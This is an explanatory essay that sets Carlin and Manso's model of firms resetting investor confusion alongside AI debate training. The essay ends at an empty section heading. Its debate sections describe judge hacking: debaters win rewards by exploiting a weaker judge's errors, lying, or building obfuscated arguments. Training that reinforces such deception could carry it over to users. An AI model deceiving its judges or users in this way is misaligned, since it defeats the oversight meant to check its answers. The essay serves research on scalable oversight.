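# Obfuscation and learning in repeated markets and in AI debate training

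## What do obfuscation and AI debate have in common?

In economics, obfuscation means making a product harder to assess in order to profit from customers' mistakes. In AI safety research, debate is a method of training or supervising AI systems in which two systems argue against each other and a weaker judge, human or machine, decides who wins. A debater can gain from the judge's mistakes, much as a seller can from a customer's. The judge or customer may learn from those mistakes, and the debater or seller may respond by finding a new way to confuse them.

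### A cheap fund that stops being cheap

Suppose a company sells two money funds, which are mutual funds holding safe, short-term debt. The funds hold much the same assets, so they differ mainly in their fees. On a $10,000 holding, fund A charges $70 a year and fund B charges $20. Customers who know this buy B, while the rest choose at random, and the company earns more from those who choose A. Over time, more customers learn about the fees, so A loses customers and the extra income shrinks. The company then opens fund C with a $20 fee and gradually raises B's fee to $60. Attentive customers notice and move to C. The others who had learned that B was the cheapest fund still believe it, although it is no longer true.

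Carlin and Manso (2010), in *Obfuscation, Learning, and the Evolution of Investor Sophistication*, use this manoeuvre to illustrate their mathematical model of a firm that renews its customers' confusion. They took the idea from fee-setting in the money-fund industry, which Christoffersen and Musto (2002) had studied in *Demand Curves and the Pricing of Money Management*. Christoffersen and Musto start from the idea that customers who care about performance leave a poor fund, so a fund that has already lost them faces demand that is less sensitive to performance. The three-fund story is a stylised example and does not describe any one company's actions.

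Carlin and Manso say that the company "refreshes" its customers when it changes the products. "Reset" is a plainer word, because the change returns investors' knowledge to its starting level. A small group of experts keeps up with every change, but everyone else has to learn again.

### Two debaters and a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate for questions whose answers a person cannot check directly. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

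Their example is a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. This persuades the judge to favour Alaska until Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The full case for either place would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints. The judge doesn't need to examine all of it, because the debate follows a single path to a statement that the judge can assess and that neither debater expects to overturn. If both debaters play well, that path is evidence about the whole tree.

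All this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether it holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. If it does, a debater does best by being honest, because the opponent gains by exposing a falsehood. But the same zero-sum reward favors lying where the claim fails. It could fail, for instance, against an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument that reaches a false conclusion through a flaw that neither debater nor the judge can feasibly locate.

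Researchers deliberately make the judge weaker than the debaters to imitate a future in which AI systems know more than the people or models supervising them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a short story but showed the judge only their arguments and brief verified quotations from it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead had a highly capable model argue about unfamiliar science and technology, with non-experts and less capable models as judges.

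To see what the opponent contributes, experimenters need a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge for one of two answers, chosen at random. They meant it as a worst case of ordinary training on human approval, since nobody contradicts a dishonest adviser. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which uses language models as judges, cautions that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. A real assistant might be right far more often.

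### Why a verdict rewards persuasion

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, each response gets a score, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce responses like the high-scoring ones. A simple program can score responses to a maths problem with a known answer, but no such program exists for essays, open-ended research or judgement calls, so developers use a judge's verdict as the score.

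Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, show how a judge's verdict becomes a reward. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the judge is itself a model. One of Google's Gemini models solves a maths problem as Alice and criticises the solution as Bob. A smaller Gemini model reads both texts and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. The researchers sample that decision eight times and average the votes, so if six of the eight favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The researchers have the correct answers (the ground truth), but in the debate runs they use them only to measure how often the judge errs, not to calculate the rewards.

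True and false answers that convince the judge therefore earn the same reward, and training strengthens both. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, compares this to hiring a physicist and paying them by how good their answers look to a layperson. The pay scheme encourages lazy and incorrect answers, even though nobody asked for them. Researchers call it judge hacking when a model learns to win approval through the judge's errors instead of by being right. These errors might come from a person's prior beliefs and biases or from the quirks of a model judge.

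In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that accompanies the paper of the same name, Brown-Cohen and Kenton observe that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task. They also hypothesise more broadly that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will exploit its flaws unless something else in the training prevents it. They propose debate as a way to prevent this. If Alice submits a wrong answer that the judge would otherwise accept, Bob gets more reward by pointing out the mistake.

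But Bob's reward comes from the verdict too, and he doesn't have to be honest. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare him to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as he can whether or not the client is guilty, and they accept that he may lie. They want a good first answer from Alice, and after training they keep only that answer. A customer who picks the wrong fund pays too much for a while, but because these debates train a model, a judge's mistake reinforces the behaviour that caused it, and the finished model may behave the same way with its users.

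The fund company and the dishonest debater both profit from another party's mistakes. In the basic version of Carlin and Manso's model, the company is a monopolist that chooses when to confuse its customers. A debater in training doesn't need to plan its deception, because the algorithm reinforces whatever happened to win. The debater also faces an opponent that earns more reward for each deception it exposes, while nobody plays that role for the monopolist's customers.

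### Frozen, retrained and experienced judges

Which models learn during debate training matters a great deal. Kenton and colleagues use a frozen judge, a model that is never updated, so its weaknesses persist. Once a debater finds a trick that exploits one, it needs no new trick unless the opposing debater, the only other model that can adapt, learns to answer it.

A retrained judge is a model that its developers update, during or between rounds of training, on arguments made to fool it. Retraining makes an old trick less useful, as fund A lost its customers, and searching for a new one can become worthwhile. But retraining requires corrections, and their source limits what the judge can learn. Irving and colleagues already expected that human time would be too expensive for every debate and suggested training models to predict the human verdict. Such a model can get better at imitating a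 person without getting better at detecting falsehoods, because it also learns the person's mistakes. Corrections from ground truth avoid this problem, but a developer who had ground truth for every question could use it to reward the debaters directly and wouldn't need a judge.

Human judges can gain experience without anyone retraining them. In the study by Michael and colleagues, people judged many debates and saw the correct answer after each one. The researchers ranked them by a score:

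score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. Ignoring the small penalty for length, a judge who assigned 90 per cent to the correct answer scores about −0.15, and one who assigned it 10 per cent scores about −3.3. Confident mistakes therefore lower the score sharply, and the judge learns of them immediately. Michael and colleagues provided this feedback to help judges adjust their strategy, and they note that a working AI debate system might not be able to provide it.

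A person can also learn from debates without getting better at judging them. Carro and colleagues asked people for their opinion before and after a debate, and each participant saw only one. This design can measure whether the arguments moved someone towards the truth about a topic such as supersonic aircraft, but not whether that person would be harder to fool the next time.

In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues treated each debate as an independent game. They allowed that debaters might use information from past debates, but argued that in a zero-sum game this does not change the best way to play. That reasoning fits a judge who applies the same standard every time. If the judge changes in response to earlier arguments, the debates are no longer independent, because a debater's move today affects which moves will work tomorrow.

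### Learning speed, cost and carry-over

Fund customers and judges can be compared on three quantities. The first is learning speed, which Carlin and Manso write as λ. It is the rate at which uninformed investors come to understand the products, by reading or by talking to people who already know. For a judge, the natural measure is how many debates, corrected verdicts or rounds of retraining it takes before a particular trick stops working. A frozen judge has a learning speed of zero.

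In the market model, the company pays a fixed cost each time it resets its products to create new confusion. The equivalent in debate training is the number of attempts and training steps it takes to find a new persuasive error. The rules of the debate can increase that number. For example, a word limit on critiques, such as the one Kenton and colleagues impose, makes it harder to use confusions that take many words, though it also hinders honest explanations that need as much space.

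Carry-over is the share of what someone learned about one confusion that still protects them against the next. An investor who learned that Fund B is cheap has no carry-over once the company changes its fees, but the habit of comparing fees every January still helps with new funds, as long as fees remain what matters. Similarly, a judge might learn that one quotation was misleading, or might learn to ask for the passage around any quotation. Carlin and Manso assume zero carry-over, since a reset in their model returns the share of informed investors to its initial level, *x*₀, the share of experts.

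Old knowledge can be worse than none. In the invented example, a customer who stayed with B after the reset would pay $60, while one who chose at random among the three funds would pay $50 on average. A judge who has learned to trust a signal that debaters can later fake would be in a similar position.

### What it would mean to outpace learning

The claim that obfuscation outpaces learning could mean that more people end up fooled. The measure is then the share of investors in the wrong fund, or the share of debates in which the judge picks the wrong side. This share should preferably be averaged over time, because it will be higher just after a reset than just before one.

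It could also mean more wasted effort. Carlin and Manso treat the extra fees as a transfer from customers to the company, so the only loss to society in their basic model is the cost of the resets. They then consider further losses, such as the time people spend keeping up and the investments they avoid because the market is too confusing. In debate, the comparable waste would be the computation spent on finding and answering tricks, and the judge's time. Treating mistakes as a transfer makes less sense in debate, because a wrong verdict can damage the model being trained.

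These two measures need not change together. Suppose customers learn twice as fast and the company responds by resetting twice as often. In the learning processes that Carlin and Manso work through, the cycle then runs twice as fast. The average share of confused customers stays the same, but the company pays for twice as many resets.

A third meaning is lasting skill. Investors in that example learn quickly in every cycle but start each new one no better than they started the last, so someone who watched only one cycle could mistake their rapid improvement for lasting skill. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to test the investor or the judge on a confusion they have not met before.

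## How does a firm stay ahead of investors who learn?

The company in the three-fund story has to decide when to change its products. If it changes them too often, it spends money to confuse customers again while their earlier confusion is still profitable. If it waits too long, most customers will have found the cheapest fund. Carlin and Manso (*Review of Financial Studies*, 2011) work out the most profitable timing.

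### Investors, profits and resets

In the basic model, one company sells a family of mutual funds, and every investor buys one of the funds. At any moment, one fund is clearly the best. A fraction *x*₀ of investors are experts, who always find the best fund, even just after a change. The rest are non-experts, who are either informed and pick the best fund or uninformed and pick at random. The informed share of all investors, including the experts, is *x*, and the uninformed share is *y* = 1 − *x*.

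Over each unit of time the company earns *a* from an informed investor and a larger amount, *b*, from an uninformed one. Before the company in the story opened its third fund, an informed customer paid $20 a year and one who chose at random paid $45 on average. Ignoring the company's running costs, *a* would be 20 and *b* would be 45. At any moment its profit is

*ax* + *by* = *a* + (*b* − *a*)*y*

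The company earns at least *a* from every investor, whatever that investor knows. Only the second term, the extra income from confusion, depends on when the company changes its products.

While the products stay the same, the informed share grows:

d*x* = *f*(λ, *x*) d*t*

Here *f* is the rate at which the informed share grows, which is always positive and increases with the learning speed λ. The company can pay a fixed cost *c* at any time to reset *x* to *x*₀. It chooses its reset dates to maximise total profit minus total reset costs, discounting future amounts at an interest rate *r*.

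Each investor learns at a random moment, but there are so many investors that the share who are informed follows a predictable curve. The firm can therefore plan its resets in advance without having to check what investors know.

### Learning alone and learning from others

Carlin and Manso work through two versions of *f*. In one, investors learn alone, for instance by reading a prospectus or a financial magazine. Every uninformed investor has the same chance of learning at each moment, and the average wait is 1/λ. This gives

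d*x* = λ(1 − *x*) d*t*

*x* = 1 − (1 − *x*₀)e^(−λ*t*)

where *t* is the time since the last reset. The uninformed share decays in the way a radioactive substance does. If λ is 1, half of the uninformed investors learn within 0.69 units of time, and half of those who remain learn within the next 0.69.

In the other version, investors learn from each other. Each of them meets other investors at random, at an average rate of λ, and an uninformed investor learns whenever the other person is informed. The chance of that is *x*, so

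d*x* = λ*x*(1 − *x*) d*t*

*x* = *x*₀e^(λ*t*) / (1 − *x*₀ + *x*₀e^(λ*t*))

This is the logistic curve, which also describes simple epidemics. Knowledge spreads slowly while few investors have it, fastest when half of them do, and slowly again when few are left uninformed. The two versions differ greatly when experts are rare. If λ is 1 and only 1 per cent of investors start as experts, half of investors are informed after about 0.7 units of time when they learn alone, and after about 4.6 when they learn from each other.

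Both versions are special cases of the model in Duffie and Manso's *Information Percolation in Large Markets* (2007). In that model, people hold pieces of evidence about something uncertain, and when two people meet, both leave with the combined evidence. They may also receive new private evidence between meetings. Carlin and Manso make every piece of evidence either conclusive or worthless. Removing the meetings then gives the first version, and removing the new private evidence gives the second.

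Under this simplification, no investor can know that one fund is overpriced while remaining unsure which is best. Another difference matters more for whether learners can keep up. In Duffie and Manso's model, the fact people are learning about never changes, so more evidence brings them closer to the truth on average. Carlin and Manso keep the learning process but add a company that can change the right answer.

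### Why the best plan is a fixed cycle

Each reset returns the informed share to its starting value, *x*₀. The profits, the cost, the interest rate and the way people learn are also unchanged, and the company still has an infinite future ahead of it. It faces the same problem as at the start, so the same waiting time is best. The best plan is therefore to reset at equal intervals of length *t*∗ (Proposition 1 of the paper).

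To find *t*∗, let *V* be the value of the business at the start of a cycle. If every cycle lasts for a time *t*, the company collects one cycle's profit, pays for a reset, and then owns a business worth *V* again:

*V* = (discounted profit from one cycle) − e^(−*rt*)*c* + e^(−*rt*)*V*

The factor e^(−*rt*) converts an amount due at the end of the cycle into its value at the beginning. Solving for *V* gives

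*V* = [(discounted profit from one cycle) − e^(−*rt*)*c*] / (1 − e^(−*rt*))

and *t*∗ is the cycle length that makes this as large as possible.

That calculation compares only plans with equal cycles, so Carlin and Manso also have to rule out irregular ones. Suppose the company uses some other interval once and then returns to the best fixed cycle. It can't get more than *V*, because *V* already reflects the best choice of interval. The same is true for each interval in an irregular plan. When Carlin and Manso discount and add these inequalities, the value of continuing after each reset cancels against the next inequality, which shows that the whole irregular plan is worth at most *V*.

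### A worked example

For their illustrations, Carlin and Manso set *a* = 10, *b* = 15, *c* = 1, *x*₀ = 0.5, λ = 1 and *r* = 0.03. The model doesn't specify a unit of time. If the unit is a year, the interest rate is 3 per cent and learning alone takes an uninformed investor a year on average.

Without discounting, which makes little difference here, the company wants the highest average profit per unit of time. Right after a reset, half of its customers are uninformed and its profit is 12.5. As they learn, the profit falls towards 10. The table shows what the company would earn from cycles of different lengths if investors learned alone.

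| Cycle length | Uninformed share just before a reset | Average profit after paying for resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 9.97 |
| 1 | 18% | 10.58 |
| 1.38 | 13% | 10.63 |
| 2 | 7% | 10.58 |
| 4 | 1% | 10.36 |
| No resets | Approaches 0% | Approaches 10.00 |

Resetting every half unit of time is worse than never resetting, because each reset costs the company 1 and brings in only 0.98 in extra income. A cycle of 4 is too long, because almost all customers are informed for much of it. The best length is about 1.38, when roughly one customer in eight is still uninformed.

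At that point the company's current profit has fallen to 10.63, the same as its average over the whole cycle, including the cost of the reset. Waiting raises the average until then and lowers it afterwards. Foresters face a similar problem when deciding when to fell trees and replant, as does an animal deciding when to leave a berry bush that is running out of berries.

The exact condition follows from this rule. Current profit equals average profit when *t* times the current profit equals the cycle's total profit minus *c*. The income of *a* from every investor appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

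(*b* − *a*) × [(total of *y* over the cycle) − *t* × (*y* at the end)] = *c*

When investors learn alone, *y* at the end of the cycle is (1 − *x*₀)e^(−λ*t*), and its total over the cycle is (1 − *x*₀)(1 − e^(−λ*t*))/λ. Substituting these and rearranging gives

1 − (1 + λ*t*)e^(−λ*t*) = λ*c* / ((*b* − *a*)(1 − *x*₀))

The left side rises from 0 towards 1 as the cycle gets longer. In the example the right side is 1/(5 × 0.5), or 0.4, and the two sides are equal when *t* is about 1.38.

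Bringing back the 3 per cent interest rate lengthens the cycle only slightly, to a *t*∗ of about 1.39. Interest makes a reset a little less attractive because the company pays for it first and collects the extra income afterwards. If the unit of time is a year, the company changes its funds about every seventeen months. If investors learn from each other and the numbers stay the same, *t*∗ is about 1.43.

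### Profits, costs and the length of the cycle

With interest, the rule has a similar form. The company should reset when its current profit falls to *r*(*V* − *c*), which is the interest it could earn on the value of a fresh start after paying for the reset. In the example, *V* is about 355, so the company resets when its profit reaches 0.03 × 354, or about 10.62. For any way of learning, this condition is equivalent to

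(*b* − *a*) ∫₀ᵗ e^(−*rs*) [*y*(*s*) − *y*(*t*)] d*s* = *c*

The difference in square brackets is how many more investors were uninformed at an earlier time *s* in the cycle than are uninformed now. The integral adds up these differences over the cycle so far, with discounting. It is zero just after a reset, when nobody has learned yet, and grows as investors learn. The company resets when the left side reaches *c*. Because the left side only rises, it can reach *c* only once, so there is a single best cycle length.

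The rest of Proposition 2 follows from the same condition. A higher *b* makes confusion more valuable, so the left side reaches *c* sooner and the cycle shortens. In the example, raising *b* from 15 to 20 cuts *t*∗ from 1.39 to about 0.83. A higher *c* makes the company wait longer, and doubling it to 2 raises *t*∗ to about 3.1. A higher *a* also lengthens the cycle, because the company loses less when a customer becomes informed. Only the ratio of *c* to *b* − *a* matters, so doubling the cost and the extra income together leaves the timing unchanged.

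If resets cost too much, the company never makes one. Suppose that every investor has become informed. One reset would then buy the company a single round of confusion, which fades as the non-experts learn again. When investors learn alone, the discounted extra income from this round is

(*b* − *a*)(1 − *x*₀) / (*r* + λ)

which is about 2.43 in the example. This is the cost ceiling. A company that would have to pay 2.43 or more for a reset does better to leave its products alone, however long its customers have been informed. Just below the ceiling it does reset, but only after a very long wait. The same numbers give a ceiling of about 3.35 when investors learn from each other, because confusion takes longer to clear and one round of it earns more.

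### Knowledge that never accumulates

The informed share rises gradually and then drops suddenly, in a repeating cycle. In the example with investors who learn alone, it climbs from 50 per cent to about 88 per cent, then drops back to 50 per cent at time 1.39. The next drops come at 2.78 and 4.17, and every cycle is identical. If the company had left its funds unchanged, more than 99 per cent of investors would have been informed by time 4.17.

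In each cycle, about three quarters of non-experts find the best fund before the company resets, then lose what they learned when it does. On average, a non-expert is uninformed for slightly more than half of each cycle, and experience does not reduce this.

The best cycle of resets raises the present value of the company's extra income from uninformed investors from about 2.4 to about 45. The resets cost about 23.5, so the company keeps nearly 22. It therefore spends more than half of the extra income on producing the confusion, and this spending counts as waste in the basic model.

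### How much depends on the full reset

Carlin and Manso assume that the company can return the informed share all the way to *x*₀, then work out how often it would want to. They don't derive this full reset from a theory of how people remember or apply what they have learned, and they don't measure it in a market. The low points of the sawtooth are all at *x*₀ because of this assumption, so it would be circular to cite them as evidence that investors can't accumulate knowledge.

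If some learning carried over from one cycle to the next, the proof that equal cycles are best would not apply, because the company would not face the same problem after each reset. Suppose that half of the non-experts who had learned in the first cycle of the example could still identify the best fund after the reset. The second cycle would then begin with about 69 per cent of investors informed, instead of 50 per cent. Resetting might still be profitable, but each reset would restore less confusion.

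The assumption can also overstate how well investors do. In the three-fund story, a non-expert whose knowledge is out of date stays with fund B, but under the assumption they go back to choosing at random.

In *When a little knowledge really is dangerous* (2010), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology article about the research, Manso says that firms still have plenty of room to alter what they sell after unsophisticated investors have learned a little. This claim is more modest than the assumption, because it could be true even if each change wiped out only part of what investors had learned.

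The model's non-experts also learn nothing from the resets themselves. The company changes its funds at regular intervals, so a customer who has lived through ten changes might reasonably expect an eleventh and compare the fees again when it came, but no non-expert in the basic model can do this. An extension lets investors become experts by paying a cost that differs from person to person. Those who would benefit enough do so, but they choose only once, before the first cycle. Carlin and Manso say that allowing a new choice at every reset would give similar results if the analysis is limited to equilibria in which behaviour depends on the current situation and not on the history that led to it. They acknowledge that other equilibria might exist. Limiting the analysis this way excludes customers who become wary because of past resets.

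Customers could also refuse to buy what they don't understand. Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2023) point out in *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* that models of deliberate obfuscation generally need unsophisticated consumers, because others would eventually stop demanding products they understood poorly. Carlin and Manso address part of this objection in another extension, in which non-experts can stay out of the market. Each non-expert weighs the benefit of owning a fund against the amount they expect to lose to the company, taking its future resets into account. Those who buy know they will sometimes overpay but still consider the fund worth having.

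When people stay out of the market, the company waits longer between resets, which gives those who remain more time to learn. This happens because the extra income from confusion depends on how many people buy, while the cost of a reset stays the same. If only half of the investors in the example bought a fund, with the same proportion of experts among them, the effect on timing would be the same as doubling the cost of a reset, and the cycle would lengthen from 1.39 to about 3.1.

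## Does faster learning leave fewer investors confused?

A government that wanted fewer people in the wrong fund might pay for clearer disclosures or for a website that compares fees. In Carlin and Manso's model, either measure would raise the learning speed, λ. The company would then change when it confuses its customers, and it might do so more often.

### How learning speed affects the timing of resets

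Carlin and Manso state in Proposition 3 that resets become rare when learning is either very slow or very fast. If investors hardly learn at all, they stay confused, and the company has little reason to pay for a reset. If they learn almost at once, each reset creates too little confusion to cover its cost. Resets are most frequent in between, so a graph of the cycle length *t*∗ against λ is U-shaped.

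The company stops resetting altogether when investors learn very fast. In the proof in Carlin and Manso's January 2010 draft, it also stops when they learn very slowly, but this conflicts with their Proposition 9, in which the highest reset cost worth paying rises as learning slows. When investors learn alone and slowly, the company still resets eventually, but the wait grows without limit as λ approaches zero, so correcting the proof doesn't change the U shape.

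On the left side of the U, a small rise in λ shortens the cycle. Carlin and Manso conclude that a small education programme can lower welfare when people learn slowly, and that a planner might do better to make learning harder. To make the cycle longer than it was at the start, a programme has to be large enough to move λ well past the bottom of the U. In their baseline example, with investors learning alone and no interest, the shortest cycle comes at a λ of about 1.3. Starting from a λ of 0.5, a programme would have to raise λ to about 2.2, more than four times as high, before the company reset less often than it did at the start.

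### Waste and confusion

Carlin and Manso warn in the abstract of their 2009 working paper that education may increase wasteful obfuscation, "further disorienting investors". But in their basic model, an education programme can lower welfare even while reducing the number of people who end up in the wrong fund and overpay, because the model counts only the company's spending on resets as waste, not the extra fees.

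The table applies the timing condition to the baseline example at several learning speeds, again assuming that investors learn alone and there is no interest. The figures follow from Carlin and Manso's equations, but Carlin and Manso do not report them.

| Learning speed λ | Cycle length | Reset costs per unit of time | Extra fees per unit of time | Average uninformed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
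| 0.1 | 3.14 | 0.32 | 2.15 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.61 | 1.70 | 34% |
| 1 | 1.38 | 0.73 | 1.36 | 27% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 16% |
| 2.5 or more | No resets | 0 | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0% |

When λ rises from 0.1 to 1, the company resets more than twice as often, yet the average uninformed share falls by more than a third. Customers pay 0.79 less in extra fees per unit of time. The company loses that income and also spends 0.41 more on resets, which accounts for the entire fall in welfare. Confusing customers also becomes less profitable, as the company spends about 15 per cent of its extra fees on resets when λ is 0.1 and 84 per cent when λ is 2.

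In *When a little knowledge really is dangerous*, Manso says that "small increments of education can hurt everyone". In the basic model they hurt only the company. His claim depends on costs that the basic model leaves out, such as the time people spend relearning the market after each change. Those costs could matter, because non-experts relearn more often when resets speed up. In the example, when λ rises from 0.5 to 1, a typical non-expert learns 0.54 times per unit of time instead of 0.34. For the extra effort to cancel what the non-expert saves in fees, each round of learning would have to cost about 3.4, which is what a non-expert loses by overpaying for 0.7 units of time.

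### Why the uninformed share falls

This result holds beyond the example whenever λ changes only how fast investors move along a learning curve, not the curve's shape, as in both of Carlin and Manso's learning processes. The proof below is not in their paper, but it needs only their timing condition.

Let *u* = λ*t* measure how far investors have moved along the curve since the last reset, and let *Y*(*u*) be the share who are still uninformed at that point. Without interest, the timing condition from the basic model becomes

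(*b* − *a*) × [∫₀ᵘ *Y*(*v*) d*v* − *uY*(*u*)] = λ*c*

The left side rises with *u*, because *Y* falls as investors learn. If λ goes up, the right side goes up, so *u* at the moment of the reset must go up too. The average uninformed share over a cycle is

(1/*u*) ∫₀ᵘ *Y*(*v*) d*v*

which is the average height of a falling curve between 0 and *u*. Extending the stretch to a larger *u* adds lower points, so the average falls.

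The company lets faster learners learn more before it resets. When customers learn twice as fast, it resets less than twice as often, because each reset costs the same as before but confuses them for only half as long.

Interest does not change the conclusion. The discounted timing condition can be rewritten as

(*b* − *a*) ∫₀ᵘ [(1 − e^(−*rv*/λ)) / *r*] × [−*Y*′(*v*)] d*v* = *c*

where −*Y*′(*v*) is the rate at which the uninformed share falls along the curve. For a given *u*, a higher λ makes the first bracket smaller, so *u* has to rise to restore the balance.

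The proof assumes that education changes only λ, and not the cost of a reset, the extra income from an uninformed investor or the number of experts.

### When firms can change more than their timing

In a different model, wasteful spending can also rise while confusion falls. *Curbing Obfuscation* (Gu and Wenzel, 2020) models two firms that choose how complex to make their offers and then compete on price. Consumers refuse to buy an offer they do not understand, and education reduces the share of them whom a given amount of complexity confuses. Under some conditions, the firm that obfuscates responds by adding complexity, but not enough to offset the education, so fewer consumers are confused. Consumers gain, but total welfare falls because the firm spends more on obfuscation.

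Gu and Wenzel also find conditions under which education harms consumers. For instance, a programme might make people less careful, so that each further bit of complexity confuses more of them than before. If this effect is strong enough, the firm adds so much complexity that more consumers are confused overall. Carlin and Manso's model does not include this effect, because a reset returns investors to the same starting point however quickly they learn.

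Firms can also respond by changing prices, which Carlin and Manso hold fixed in the monopoly case. Kosfeld and Schüwer (2017), in *Add-on pricing in retail financial markets and the fallacies of consumer education*, model banks that exploit customers who overlook extra charges. Educating customers helps those who learn, but banks then raise prices for the others, and overall welfare can fall.

A simulated market gives some evidence that choosing more accurately does not always get buyers a better deal. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026), a language model chose between two sellers' subscription contracts. It picked a best offer 84 per cent of the time with a calculator, and 69 per cent of the time when each contract came with a verified total price. Ning then calculated which prices and descriptions the sellers might settle on against each kind of buyer. In the worst of these outcomes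 for consumers, their surplus was 33 with the calculator and 53 with verified totals. This advantage for verified totals is fragile, because it ranged from −13 to 34 when Ning resampled the market scenarios and recalculated the sellers' choices.

### Training more experts

Education can raise the share of experts instead of the learning speed. Carlin and Manso suggest that a website would mainly raise the learning speed, λ, while compulsory financial education at school would mainly raise the share of experts, *x*₀.

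Under Proposition 4, the effect of adding experts depends on how the other investors learn. When they learn alone, each extra expert leaves fewer people to confuse, so the company always resets less often. When they learn from each other, they also learn from the experts. With almost no experts, knowledge barely spreads and the company has little reason to reset. Adding some experts speeds up everyone else's learning, so the company at first resets more often. It resets less often only once experts are common enough that the shrinking number of non-experts outweighs the faster learning.

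These figures, which Carlin and Manso do not report either, use their baseline values with a λ of 1 and no interest.

| Experts | Cycle length, learning alone | Average uninformed, learning alone | Cycle length, learning from others | Average uninformed, learning from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.83 | 67% | 2.62 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.89 | 60% | 1.50 | 80% |
| 30% | 1.06 | 43% | 1.28 | 55% |
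| 50% | 1.38 | 27% | 1.42 | 34% |
| 60% | 1.68 | 19% | 1.63 | 24% |

When investors learn from each other, resets are most frequent when the share of experts is about 30 per cent. Raising that share from 10 to 30 per cent therefore increases waste, but it also cuts the average uninformed share from 80 to 55 per cent. As with λ, a planner who looked only at the frequency of resets would count this as a failure.

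Carlin and Manso also suggest that a good default fund could let customers do as well as experts without teaching them anything. Manso sees a drawback, since people who accept a default stop doing research and social learning stops. That would matter most where investors rely on each other for information.

### When investors choose whether to become experts

So far the number of experts has been fixed. If investors can instead pay a personal cost to become experts, more of them do so in any stable equilibrium when overcharging is more profitable or resets are cheaper (Proposition 7). This cost is a further loss to society.

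Carlin and Manso argue that faster learning can add to this loss, because more frequent resets make expertise more attractive. But faster learning also makes expertise less necessary, and when investors learn alone, this effect outweighs the first. The proof above shows that a non-expert spends less of each cycle uninformed when λ is higher, despite the extra resets, so fewer investors find it worth paying to become experts.

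The loss of experts can be large enough to reverse the main result. Suppose personal costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and 70 per cent of investors become experts when λ is 0.5. If λ doubles to 1 and the other baseline values stay the same, only 59 per cent do. Each non-expert is then uninformed 49 per cent of the time instead of 58, but there are more non-experts, so the average uninformed share of all investors rises from about 18 to 20 per cent. With costs spread this way, faster learning increases confusion if more than half of investors are experts to begin with, and reduces it if fewer than half are.

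Balzer and Young (2026), in *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation*, study a related choice in a model without resets. Their consumers misjudge their own future behaviour, as borrowers do when they expect to repay a loan early and then make only the minimum payments. Consumers can pay to discover the mistake, and more of them do so when the mistake is expensive. This restrains the firm, which earns more from each naive customer by setting harsher terms but is left with fewer naive customers.

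Education can weaken that restraint. If a programme mainly reaches people who would have learned easily anyway, those who remain naive are least likely to react to harsher terms, so the firm imposes them. But a programme that works well may reduce exploitation so much that fewer people bother to become sophisticated. A survey that counted sophisticated consumers would then show a decline, even though consumers were better off.

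### Does competition help?

Proposition 8 extends the model to several firms. Competition for informed investors drives the profit from them to zero, while uninformed investors choose a firm at random and pay as much as they are willing to. With *n* firms, each gets 1/*n* of the uninformed investors but still pays the full cost of its resets. Adding firms therefore lengthens the cycles, and with enough firms the resets stop. The result still holds if part of the cost shrinks with a firm's market share, as long as some of it is fixed.

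Carlin and Manso leave the effect on the industry's total spending ambiguous, but under their equations it can rise even as each firm's cycle gets longer. Suppose an uninformed investor is worth 5, a reset costs each firm 0.1, half of investors are experts, and the rest learn alone with a λ of 1. Going from five firms to ten lengthens each firm's cycle from 0.82 to 1.38 and lowers the average uninformed share from 34 to 27 per cent, but total spending on resets rises from 0.61 to 0.73 per unit of time. That spending drops to zero only when there are 25 firms or more.

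Carlin and Manso caution that Proposition 8 may not hold in every market. Carlin reached the opposite conclusion in *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (2009), using a model in which firms choose prices and complexity once instead of renewing them. In that model, firms facing more competition tend to make their prices more complex, because complexity stops some consumers from comparing prices. Carlin and Manso accept that their result could reverse if competition made learning harder, lowering λ or *x*₀.

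Other static models support the earlier paper's result. *A More General Model of Price Complexity* (Chioveanu, 2018) reports that competition consistently increases obfuscation in them. In Chioveanu's own model, when there are very many firms, they almost always choose complex prices. Whether this hurts consumers depends on whether each additional complex offer confuses fewer or more people than the last. If it confuses fewer, industry profits approach their highest possible level. If it confuses more, a single firm that simplifies its prices can inform many consumers at once, and profits approach zero. Greater consumer sophistication lowers average prices in this model without making complex prices less common, so the amount of complexity in a market is a poor guide to the harm it does.

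A fall in the number of confused consumers also doesn't necessarily mean that consumers are better off. In Balzer and Young's model, competition can make consumers worse off, because a firm that softened its terms would look less attractive to naive customers and lose them to a rival. Whenever this happens, the market appears to be correcting people's mistakes, because more consumers pay to become sophisticated and protect themselves from harsher contracts.

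### If some knowledge survives each reset

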